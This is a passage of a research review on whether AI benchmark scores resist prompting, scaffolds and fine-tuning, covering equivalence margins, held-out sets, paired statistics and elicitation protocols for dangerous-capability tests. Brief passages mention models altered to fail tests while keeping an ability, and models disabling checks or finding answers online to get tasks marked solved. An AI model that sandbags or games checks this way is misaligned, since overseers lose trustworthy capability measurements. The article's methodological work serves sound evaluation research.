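# Independent tests of claims that AI benchmarks resist fine-tuning and prompting

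## What the claim says and what a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one piece of software connecting it to the games and 99.9% with another. The software behind the higher score kept the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

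Elicitation is work done to get a model to show the ability it has, such as writing a better prompt, building better software around the model, or training it further. People who build a benchmark sometimes make a resistance claim, which is the claim that elicitation changes the benchmark's scores little or not at all. They usually have a stake in being right, so the claim needs an independent test, designed, run and reported by people who neither built the benchmark nor gain from the result.

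### What goes into a score

The prompt is the text that the model receives with the task. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. Small differences in wording can change a score a lot. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested several models on Caesar ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With ordinary English words and a shift of six, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 40% exactly right when the prompt just stated the task, and 11% when the prompt also told it to output only the answer. The likely reason is that, without that instruction, GPT-4o wrote out the letters one by one before answering, though only when decoding. The 40% is the average of its 80% accuracy on decoding and zero on encoding.

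Longer tasks also need a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much a scaffold can lower a model's score. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game more or less afresh each turn. Changing both features roughly tripled its score on the public games. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize has since decided to report results from both kinds of scaffold.

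A score also depends on the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may read and write on a task. A model with a large budget can reason for longer or try more solutions. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) gives this as the reason why OpenAI's December 2024 score of 88% on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark is not comparable with previous contestants' scores, since OpenAI's run had practically unlimited computing power and theirs had very little.

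The scoring rule turns what the model did into a number, and it is easy to forget that somebody chose it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the score for a completed level as

min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number that the model took. A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level. A plain ratio would have given it 50%. One consequence is that a scaffold can raise the score without the model completing a single extra level, just by cutting out wasted moves.

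Finally, a benchmark score depends on the model itself, which fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on rewards (reinforcement learning). Targeted fine-tuning aims to raise the score on one benchmark without using its test answers.

The baseline condition is the unmodified model with the prompt, scaffold and token budget that people normally use to run the benchmark. The elicitation gain is the score under the best elicitation the tester found, minus the baseline score. Both scores must come from a held-out set, meaning tasks that the tester kept out of all training, prompt selection and scaffold design. Otherwise the tester may only have found a prompt that happens to suit those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,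 2026) lists this error among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation in its guidance for outside evaluators. It also warns that too little elicitation understates what a model can do, and that elicitation that overfits to the test misstates it.

A statement about what a model can do should therefore specify the set-up in which the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, calls a statement that omits the set-up "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

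### Three things a developer may mean

The simplest resistance claim is that someone tried to raise the score and found no gain. *RELIC* (2025), which introduces a benchmark where a model must judge whether a string fits a grammar, reports fine-tuning two small open models, the one- and four-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. Their accuracy stayed within the error bars of the original models. *RealMath* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of research-level mathematics, reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. After fine-tuning, the model fit the training examples well but showed no statistically significant improvement on the test.

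Results like these apply only to the models and methods tested. A larger model or longer training might still produce a gain, and a short test can miss a gain that exists. A careful claim of "no gain" therefore needs an equivalence margin fixed in advance, which is the largest score change that would still count as no meaningful change.

Another developer may concede that scores go up but say that the gains do not carry over to unseen tasks. *RICA* (2020), a benchmark of commonsense inference, is an early example. Fine-tuning brought some language models close to 90% on statements much like the ones they had trained on, but it did not produce similar gains on a more varied, human-edited set.

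*ARC-AGI-3* makes this argument about scaffolds. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. In a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of them. In the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without it. The paper takes this as clear evidence that performance on seen games does not translate to unseen ones. But TR87 is not among the three games the paper names as the basis for the work, which makes the example a little odd. If the scaffold's builders had not seen TR87, the gain did carry over to one new game, though not to BP35.

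In the remaining version of the claim, a gain may be real and may even carry over, but it should not count because it comes from the human who designed the prompt or scaffold. The same paper argues that a score should reflect the model's intelligence, not the cleverness of people who built a system especially for the benchmark. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, later ruled out scaffolds that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them and their cost.

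This is a decision about what the benchmark should measure, so no experiment can refute it, though one can ask whether the developer applies it consistently. It seems reasonable if the aim is to find out how a model handles something new without help. Someone worried about misuse has no reason to accept it, because criminals can also write scaffolds.

An invented example shows how these claims differ. Suppose a benchmark has 300 logic puzzles, and a model solves 20% of them in the baseline condition. An outside team studies 200 of the puzzles, writes a scaffold containing the tricks it noticed, and gets 70% on those 200. On the 100 puzzles it set aside, where the baseline is also 20%, the same scaffold gets 22%. A developer who said that no scaffold could raise the score on these puzzles is wrong, because this one raised it to 70% on the 200 the team studied. A developer who said that gains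 would not carry over to new puzzles looks right, because the elicitation gain on the held-out set is only two puzzles. A developer who holds that human tricks should not count can dismiss all of these scores, and could still do so if the held-out score were 60%.

### Contamination is a different problem

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test tasks or answers in a model's training data. Developers often mention it together with tuning to the test. For instance, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) cites "the risk of overfitting and data contamination" as the reason for reporting top scores only on non-public tasks. Keeping tasks secret helps against both, since nobody can train on a task or tune a prompt to it without having it. But a better prompt or scaffold developed on other tasks may still work well on the secret ones.

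Contamination raises a model's score above what its ability warrants, because the model has memorized answers, while poor elicitation lowers the score below that level.

A benchmark can resist contamination and still be sensitive to prompting or fine-tuning. Musawi and Lu designed their cipher test to be what they call contamination resistant, meaning that anyone can generate new tasks of the same difficulty with almost no effort, and having seen old ones should give no advantage. Yet changing the prompt lowered the score on this test from 40% to 11%. *MatheMagic* (2025) generates arithmetic problems under altered rules, so that memorised answers are useless. But training a model on examples of a single altered rule raised accuracy on that rule by more than 50 percentage points in two of nine cases. Some of the other rules gave only modest gains, and on one the trained model did worse than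 before.

Task familiarity is experience with a benchmark's format and type of question. It differs from both contamination and the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. GPT-4o scored 82% on Musawi and Lu's ciphers with a shift of three, much higher than on those with a shift of six. They attribute the gap to contamination, because shift-three ciphers are more common on the web. Memory probably explains part of it, since accuracy at shift three fell to 16% when nonsense words replaced English ones. But training on many such ciphers would also make a model more familiar with the task, which would help it on new examples.

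Targeted fine-tuning gives a model practice with a benchmark's format, so its gains are hard to interpret. A 50-point improvement alone does not show whether the model acquired the ability during training or already had it and needed to learn the format.

### What a low score shows

All this matters most when the score is low and somebody wants to draw a conclusion from it. Call a model's score in the baseline condition s₀, and let s* be the highest score that it could reach under any elicitation that people might realistically try. Then s* is at least s₀, since the baseline is one of the options. Better elicitation can push this lower bound up, but no number of failed attempts turns it into a ceiling. A true resistance claim with an equivalence margin m would supply one:

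s₀ ≤ s* ≤ s₀ + m

If the claim is true, a model with a baseline score of 5% and a margin of 3 points could not score above 8%, and the low score would be good evidence that the ability is absent (assuming that the benchmark measures the ability). If the claim is false, the 5% is only a lower bound on what the model could score. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model of testing to reach a similar conclusion, that tests of behaviour give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound unless the system under test cooperates.

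AI developers rely on low scores in this way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind would argue that a model is too weak to help someone cause severe harm. The company picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, runs the model on them, and treats failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability and so doesn't need extra safeguards against misuse. The argument only works if the model made a real attempt at the tasks with decent tools, so Shah and colleagues add capability elicitation, which aims for the score the model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use.

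They give several reasons for the extra work. Anyone who steals a model, or downloads one with open weights, can fine-tune away the safeguards that made it refuse. New techniques also appear after release, when it may be too late to add protection. In one case they cite, techniques including tool use and step-by-step reasoning improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Elicitation also helps check that nobody has altered a model to fail the test while keeping the ability being tested.

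Shah and colleagues leave open how much elicitation is enough. They say that there will always be some way of improving a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear boundary. A developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety effort. A claim that a benchmark resists fine-tuning and prompting would, if true, answer the question for that benchmark, because further elicitation would gain nothing. But the claim is in tension with their remark that some improvement is always available. The improvements on some benchmarks may be too small to matter, but a developer has to try elicitation to show that.

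The rules now call for elicitation but don't specify how much. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match the capabilities of potential misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's framework, which promises prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, and found no empirical case that these would be comprehensive enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time were generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

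## What benchmark developers have claimed and how they tested it

Developers seldom claim outright that nobody can raise the scores on their benchmark. More often they run one small experiment, see little or no gain, and draw a conclusion about why models find the tasks hard. Readers can easily mistake that conclusion for a claim that the scores can't be raised. *RELIC* and *RealMath* each report a fine-tuning experiment of this kind, and two other benchmark papers each report a prompting experiment. The models tested range from a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to GPT-5, so the results don't support a single conclusion about language models.

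### Fine-tuning without a gain

*RELIC* tests whether models can tell if a string fits a grammar, which is a list of rules for building strings. For example, under the rules S → A B, A → x and B → y, the string "x y" fits the grammar and "y x" does not. The benchmark's grammars can have hundreds of rules, and its strings can be up to 50 symbols long. Random guessing would score 50%. The two small Gemma models scored about 49%, and OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 70%.

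The developers tested whether the Gemma models scored poorly because they hadn't understood the task. They picked 100 of the benchmark's 200 grammars, set aside 20% of the data for validation, and trained both models on the standard prompt followed by the correct answer. They trained each model with five different random seeds and stopped each run after five passes through the data, because validation loss then began to rise. Accuracy did not change significantly, so they concluded that failure to understand the task was not the main reason for the low scores.

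This conclusion is much narrower than a resistance claim, and the experiment supports it fairly well. A model that only needed to learn what the question meant should have done so with that much practice. The developers could fairly say that they never set out to show that training cannot raise the score. They note that the models were small and that training on full derivations might work better than training on labels. They also expect that few-shot prompting could raise accuracy, because solved examples might let a model pick up shallow cues, such as which symbols tend to occur together in valid strings, so they want people to run the benchmark zero-shot.

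Anyone who wants to use the result for more than this runs into a problem with the training data. Each training example ended in the bare answer, with no working before it. But the paper's own theory implies that a language model cannot solve the task in general without working. If G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, the number of reasoning steps has to grow at least as fast as

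G · ℓ^1.7

so doubling the length of the string more than triples the work. A model trained to answer at once does none of it. In effect, the training taught the two models to skip the one thing that could have helped with the harder strings. The same recipe would probably fail on a much larger model too, and that would say little about what better training could do.

The experiment does give some evidence about shortcuts. A model can learn shallow cues from labels alone, but the two models apparently found none that worked on the validation strings. A bigger model might find cues that a small one misses.

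Other results in the same paper suggest scores have room to rise. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, could describe a correct method and often followed it on short strings. On longer strings they increasingly dropped it and guessed. Their use of reasoning tokens peaked early, at roughly a tenth of the limit, then fell as the strings got longer. Token use fell in the same way for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden. The developers call this "quiet quitting" and think the best reasoning models could succeed on hard tasks if they applied better strategies. If so, a prompt or a training run that kept a model on the correct method should raise its score, but the paper's fine-tuning experiment didn't try this.

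*RealMath* used fine-tuning for a different reason, to test whether its questions could make a model better at mathematics. The benchmark turns theorems from research papers into questions with one exact answer. For instance, a theorem that counts a certain kind of permutation becomes a question with the answer n²/4 + 1. The developers trained GPT-4o-mini on 500 of their 633 questions from mathematics papers, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and tested it on the other 133. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the right answers, fell on the training questions but ended higher than it began on the test questions, the usual sign that a model is memorizing its training data.

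The developers infer from the lack of a significant gain that the questions are not hard merely because they are unfamiliar. They suggest that current models lack specialized knowledge or skills that simple fine-tuning cannot supply. The GPT-4o-mini result is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because that was the weakest model they tested on these questions, scoring 12.5% against 49.1% for o3.

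The rising test loss also has more than one possible explanation. The 500 final answers may contain little that a model can apply to other problems, which seems plausible, since a model can learn almost nothing about one theorem's formula from another's. The training settings may also have been poor. Someone determined to raise the score would have stopped training earlier, collected more data, or trained the model on written-out proofs.

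The size of the test matters as well. At 12.5%, a model gets about 17 of 133 questions right. The developers repeated the evaluation five times, which averages out the randomness in the model's answers but does not add any questions. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.125 × 0.875/133) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

If the scores before and after training are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so a gain would have to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true threshold is probably lower because both versions of the model answered the same questions. Even so, a test of this size cannot reliably distinguish a score of 12.5% from one of, say, 17%, which would mean a third more correct answers.

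Neither fine-tuning experiment set an equivalence margin, a threshold below which a change in score counts as not meaningful. If the developers had announced a margin of 3 points beforehand, readers could see that 133 questions were too few to show that any change was smaller than that.

### Changing the prompt

Scores on *RealMath* can depend heavily on what the prompt contains. Each question from a research paper normally comes with all the text that precedes the theorem. On the computer science questions, o4-mini scored 42.3% with this text and 21.6% without it. This is hardly a fair test of prompt wording, since the omitted text includes definitions the model needs, but it shows how much the developer's choice of baseline condition can affect the score.

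The most direct check on wording itself comes from *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which asks models to set up fluid simulations in OpenFOAM, a free program that engineers use to study flows of air and water. A simulation typically needs six or seven configuration files totaling 300 to 600 lines. The model succeeds if the simulation runs and its result has a normalized squared error of at most 10% against a reference solution.

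On the 16 hardest cases, they used o3 to refine the human-written prompts and tried five versions on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without a scaffold. The best version raised the success rate from 0.7% to 1.2%. They take this as a sign that the original instructions were already effective.

Instructions that fail more than 99% of the time are hard to call "effective". A single success on 16 cases would be 6.25%, so the two figures are presumably averages over many runs. They differ by one success in every 200 attempts, a relative rise of about 70%, but neither difference means much when the rates are so close to zero.

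A more likely explanation is that better wording could not fix the errors. Without a scaffold, the model has to write every file in one attempt and gets no feedback on whether the simulation runs. Typical errors include missing files, undefined keywords, and boundary conditions for boundaries that are not in the mesh.

A scaffold can deal with such errors directly. The one that worked best, Foam-Agent, retrieves files from similar simulations for the model to imitate and has a reviewer that gives feedback on failed attempts so the model can try again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 4 of the 16 cases with both features and 2 with either one alone. The sample is small, but if the true success rate were still 1.2%, the chance of solving four or more of the 16 cases would be only about 1 in 30,000.

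The success rate also rose on the benchmark's 110 easier cases, from 4.5% to 33.6%. Some of that gain may be less impressive than it looks, because the developers made these cases by varying 11 OpenFOAM tutorials, and retrieval may sometimes give the model something close to the solution. The hard cases do not resemble the tutorials.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 2 of the 16 hard cases with MetaOpenFOAM, another scaffold with the same two components, and did slightly better with retrieval switched off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of the hard cases with either scaffold. A developer who had tried only Gemini 2.5 Flash could have wrongly reported that scaffolds make no difference on the benchmark's hard cases.

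Somasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study prompts extensively, and that retrieval and the reviewer had a much larger effect than rewording. Their prompt experiment supports at most a claim about wording, for one model from 2024 on 16 tasks. It is not evidence that the benchmark resists elicitation, because the same paper shows a gain of about 24 points from a scaffold.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a study of economic decisions, tested the most recent models in any of these checks. The researchers offered models a choice between $100 now and a larger sum later. They varied the sum, repeated each question 20 times, and estimated the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices. A higher rate means a more impatient model. To see whether the result depends on the prompt, they added a line giving the user's name and tried 36 names on six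 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The choice of name explained a statistically insignificant 0.31% of the variation in the implied interest rates, while the choice of model explained 97.9%. Fish and colleagues had expected the names to have little effect, partly because earlier research suggested that larger models are less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

This is decent evidence that an irrelevant detail doesn't affect the measurement much. It doesn't test elicitation, since nobody would add a user's name to get a better score. Adding a name doesn't change how the model works through a question, unlike Musawi and Lu's instruction to output only the answer.

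A prompt that is meant to change the choices does change them. In another version of the experiment, the prompt specified an interest rate between 1% and 20% and told the model to choose accordingly. The same six models then made the right choice 98% to 100% of the time, even though the researchers had picked sums close to the point where the two options are equally good. So a single sentence can move the implied interest rate almost anywhere in that range. (There it serves as a check that the models can follow a stated preference, and they can.)

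Because the 0.31% is a share of variation, it also depends on how much the models differ from one another, and these models differ a lot. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini behaved as if the interest rate were 3.8% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as if it were 11.3%. If all six models had been near 5%, the same small effects of the names would have made up a larger share. The number of points each model's score moved would be more useful for judging a resistance claim.

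Averaging across all six models can also hide a name's effect on one of them. When Fish and colleagues grouped the names by gender and race, they found no significant differences for five of the models, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview responded differently to men's and women's names.

The experiment also measures a preference, which has no correct answer. The same paper has benchmarks of ability, in which models buy equipment, match workers to tasks and set prices, but those tests did not include the 36 names. The paper's evidence of prompt stability therefore does not extend to ability scores, which are the ones a developer would want to protect from elicitation.

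### A benchmark where training helped

Some developers report gains on their own benchmark and present them as good news. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *oMeBench*, test whether models can work out the mechanism of a chemical reaction, which is the series of steps by which the starting molecules turn into the products. For each step, the model must name the type of step and write down the molecule that results. The stricter of their two main scores is

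S = Σ wₖ · tₖ · mₖ

where wₖ is the weight of step k and the weights add up to 1. The term tₖ is 1 if the model names the right type of step and 0 otherwise, and mₖ is 1 if the molecule is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a mechanism has four equally weighted steps, and a model gets two completely right and a third right only in type. It scores 50%, with nothing for the third step.

With one solved example in the prompt and no extra training, Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B, an open model about the size of the larger Gemma, scores 3.2%. The closed commercial models score between 25.4% and 47.6%. Xu and Zhang report that solved examples and supervised fine-tuning each improve performance substantially, and that together they make smaller models comparable to closed frontier models. "Comparable" is imprecise, but a model that starts at 3.2% would need to gain about 22 points to match the lowest-scoring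 closed model in their results.

As evidence about resistance, a gain like this is easier to interpret than a failure to find one, because a single training recipe that works refutes the claim that training cannot raise the scores. The result also makes it harder to attribute the failures on the other benchmarks to model size alone, since small models can evidently gain from training on some tasks.

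The training data may explain much of the difference. Xu and Zhang built a training set of 2,508 reactions with every step written out, more than 10,000 steps in all. *RELIC* suggests a similar approach, training on full derivations, as a next step. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it gives a reason to distrust any null result from training on answers alone.

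Part of the small models' gain may come from familiarity with the task, so it is less clear what they learned. ChemDFM, which other researchers had trained specially for chemistry, scored zero on the benchmark and wrote almost no valid molecules in the required notation, so practice with the notation alone might raise its score. Qwen-3 4B probably had more to learn than the notation, since 58% of the molecules it wrote were already valid.

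The training set is also rather close to the test set. The chemists on the project turned test reactions into 167 general templates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled each one with different chemical groups to make about 15 training reactions. Xu and Zhang removed training reactions that were exact copies of test reactions and checked that the rest did not closely resemble them. But a template keeps the mechanism, which is what a model has to work out in the test. A model could memorize the templates and do well on the reactions they came from, without being able to work out a mechanism it had never seen. To distinguish memorization from this ability, a tester would have to hold out whole families of reactions, so that no mechanism in the test had appeared in training.

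## How an independent test is designed and read

Most of the developers' own checks set no margin, asked too few questions, or used a training recipe that was very unlikely to work. An independent tester can avoid these problems but has to decide most of the test's design before running any model.

The tester first restates the claim with a numerical limit, so that a test could disprove it. For example, "training doesn't help much" becomes "no fine-tuning run within this budget raises the model's score by more than 3 points." The 3 points are the equivalence margin, and the best way to choose it is to consider how the score will be used. If a company would add safeguards at a score of 50% and the model now gets 40%, even a margin of 8 or 9 points would be strict enough.

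Researchers who choose the equivalence margin after seeing the results can largely choose the conclusion. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI math tutors, compared 15 pairs of test conditions, with 530 dialogues in each condition. Three pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and all 15 did with a margin of 10. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance, which would prevent researchers from choosing the margin afterward.

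The tester next sets up the baseline condition by recording the prompt, scaffold, token budget, model version and scoring code, and checking that together they reproduce the developer's published score. If they don't, a later gain may only come from fixing a badly run baseline. Scoring code alone can change the score. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that picks the final answer out of one model's output on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was identical. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the scoring identical even when they let the prompts and settings differ. It also warns that the company hosting a model may serve a degraded version, so it makes sense to run both conditions on the same host.

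The tester also sets an effort budget in hours, tokens and training compute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, designed its elicitation guidelines around what a small, experienced team could hopefully do within a month. Tokens add up quickly because trying 24 prompts on 500 development questions, with five answers each time, takes 60,000 answers before the real test begins. If the elicited version gets ten times as many tokens per question as the baseline, the tester should also run the baseline with the larger budget to measure the effect of the extra tokens alone.

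The tester then splits the tasks. As a starting point, the International Network suggests three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The tester uses the tuning (or development) set to choose among prompts, scaffolds and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The tester then freezes the chosen version and scores it once on the final evaluation (or held-out) set, alongside the baseline.

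These proportions suit a tester looking for a large gain. On a benchmark of 200 questions, they leave 40 to 60 for the final score, which is far too few to show that a gain is small. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester who expects to find no gain should hold out many more questions.

A gain after fine-tuning can have several causes, and controls help separate them. The tester trains one extra copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated data, to see what training does regardless of content. Another copy gets format-only training, on questions that use the benchmark's layout and answer style but are too easy to teach the ability. The tester also runs every copy on a second benchmark that measures the same ability in a different format.

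Suppose targeted fine-tuning adds 12 points, format-only training adds 9 and unrelated training adds 1, while nothing moves on the second benchmark. Most of the gain is then probably task familiarity. A developer who said that training can't raise the score would still be wrong, since the score rose by 12 points. But a user of the benchmark would have little reason to think that the model had become more able. (Some researchers make familiarity part of the design, by training every model on the task before testing.)

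### Measuring the gain

If the tester scores n held-out questions in both conditions, and elicitation turns G wrong answers into right ones and L right answers into wrong ones, the elicitation gain is

g = s₁ − s₀ = (G − L)/n

where s₀ is the baseline score and s₁ the score after elicitation.

A gain of 3 points means more on some benchmarks than on others. When the tester has a reference score s_ref that the model could plausibly reach, such as the score of a stronger model, the share of the reference gap recovered is

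R = (s₁ − s₀)/(s_ref − s₀)

With a baseline of 40% and a reference of 70%, a rise to 43% recovers 10% of the gap. R is useful only when the gap is wide. If the reference were 45%, the same three points would recover 60% of the gap, and a few lucky answers could change the result greatly.

### Why "no significant change" is weak evidence

In a hypothetical benchmark with 200 held-out questions, a model answers 80 correctly (40%) before fine-tuning and 86 (43%) afterwards. It answers 63 questions correctly both times and 97 incorrectly both times. Another 23 answers change from wrong to right, and 17 change from right to wrong.

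Since the same questions appear in both conditions, the tester should compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Let d be the share of questions whose result flips, here 40 out of 200. The standard error of the gain is

√((d − g²)/n) = √((0.20 − 0.0009)/200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +9 points. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, it would run from about −7 to +13.

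The interval includes zero, so the change isn't statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of 9 points, three times the margin. The experiment was too small to show whether the benchmark resists fine-tuning.

To support the claim, the tester needs an equivalence test. The usual one combines two one-sided tests, one to reject a fall of at least m points and the other to reject a rise of at least m points, where m is the margin. The result passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. In the example, that interval runs from about −2 to +8, so the result fails at a margin of 3.

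If the true change is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing (80% power) is roughly

n = d · ((1.645 + 1.28)/m)² = 0.20 × (2.925/0.03)² ≈ 1,900

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each one-sided test, and the 1.28 comes from the 80% power. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A true change above zero also raises that number. If fine-tuning really adds 1 point, the tester needs about 3,100 questions to show that it adds less than 3.

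Singh gives a similar formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28, which would give a sample size of about 1,370. That is enough if the tester only wants to rule out a rise of 3 points, which is all some resistance claims require. Singh's sample sizes are probably too small for the two-sided test, because the result has to fall within both limits and the power is only about 60%.

Singh's broader point still holds that the number of questions a test needs depends on how many answers flip, which isn't the same as how hard the benchmark is. He studied compressed models, which use less precise numbers so that they cost less to run. Their makers often say that compression loses almost nothing. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed versions of models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The two versions had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different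 questions right. He also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

Answers that flip between right and wrong also matter for resistance claims. If 17 wrong answers become right and 17 right answers become wrong, the model's score doesn't change, but the gains may all be in one type of question. A better training run might then keep those gains and avoid the losses.

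Repeating each question and averaging the results can narrow the interval with less work than writing new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, which can vary between runs. The noise in the answers is typically larger, and averaging reduces it. In controlled experiments, this made it possible to detect differences several times smaller. In the example, some of the 40 flips would probably be due to this noise.

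Testers also need to keep the result for each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, had 5,000 test instances but had not linked their results across conditions, so its equivalence test rested on three averages per condition, one from each run. The paper says that a paired test of individual instances would have been stronger and would have needed no further model calls. Another weakness is that the test's 5-point margin equals the smallest effect it was meant to rule out, so a pass is compatible with an effect of about that size.

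*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) handles a small test better. It used an equivalence margin of 2 points on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. It reported no equivalence test for an official test with 77 questions, because that is too few for so narrow a margin.

A statistically significant change can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models performed equivalently in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points. Four of the twelve models showed a significant difference on paired questions, but it was at most 4.8 points, so all twelve still counted as equivalent. Likewise, to refute a claim with a 3-point margin, a tester needs a confidence interval for the change that lies entirely above 3 points, not just above zero.

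### Picking a winner by luck

A small test can miss a real gain, and reporting only the best of several prompts can show a gain that isn't real. Suppose a tester writes 24 new prompts that are all exactly as good as the baseline prompt, runs them on the same 200 questions and reports the best score. Some prompts will score higher than others by luck, so the best score is likely to overstate how good its prompt is.

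*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this error. When candidates have no error in common, the measured gain of the best of K candidates exceeds its true gain on average by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the spread of the measured gains and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the candidates. The factor κ says how many standard deviations the best of K random draws lies above the mean, which is about 1.95 for 24 draws. With equally good prompts h² is zero. If any two prompts disagree on 20% of the questions, σ is about 2.2 points, and the winner beats the baseline by more than 4 points on average without being any better. In nearly a quarter of such searches, it would even pass an ordinary significance test.

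The held-out set solves this problem because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. The tester can only use it once, since scoring all 24 prompts on it and reporting the best would bring the problem back. Better error bars on the winner's score don't solve the problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary noise, which affects a comparison planned in advance, from selection bias, which comes from looking at the ranking first.

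Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested a more elaborate remedy with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. Their method freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a fresh pool of questions in two. It uses one part of each split to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. In their experiments, reporting the winning prompt's score could overstate performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

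Their main experiments weight the prompts so evenly that one with a score of 45% counts only about 5% more than one with 40%. The result is therefore close to an average over the shortlist, which can understate the score someone would get with the best prompt. A resistance claim depends on that best score, so it seems preferable to choose one prompt and score it once on held-out questions.

### Why the two verdicts are unequal

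An interval wholly above the margin refutes the claim, since one working method is enough, but an interval wholly below it is much weaker evidence for the claim, since it covers only the method the tester tried. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

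How strongly a failure supports the claim depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed. Suppose a tester thinks the claim has an even chance of being true, and that a month of work would find a gain half the time if one existed. One failed month raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 67%, and three independent failures raise it to 89%. Teams tend to try the same ideas, so three failures are usually weaker evidence than that. If the training recipe could hardly have worked, as with *RELIC*'s bare answers, the failure provides almost no evidence.

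A tester can make a failure more informative by reporting the score at several levels of effort. A score that levelled off in the first week is better evidence of resistance than one that was still rising when the budget ran out. The tester can also show that the same method raises scores elsewhere, for instance on a model with a known hidden ability.

All this assumes that the gain came from solving the tasks as intended. Models sometimes find the answers online or get a task marked as solved by disabling a check that their solution fails, and a scaffold with more tools gives them more chances to do so. The tester therefore has to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones. Signs of memorization include long verbatim quotations from existing solutions and a finished program written without any debugging when the task should have required some.

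### Published protocols

Two organizations have published elicitation protocols that overlap with this procedure, though both wrote them to find out how dangerous a model could become. In METR's protocol (2024), evaluators improve the model on a development set, then run it on a test set. They begin with basic fine-tuning for instruction following and tool use, and with the best scaffold available. Then they study the failures and sort them into three groups.

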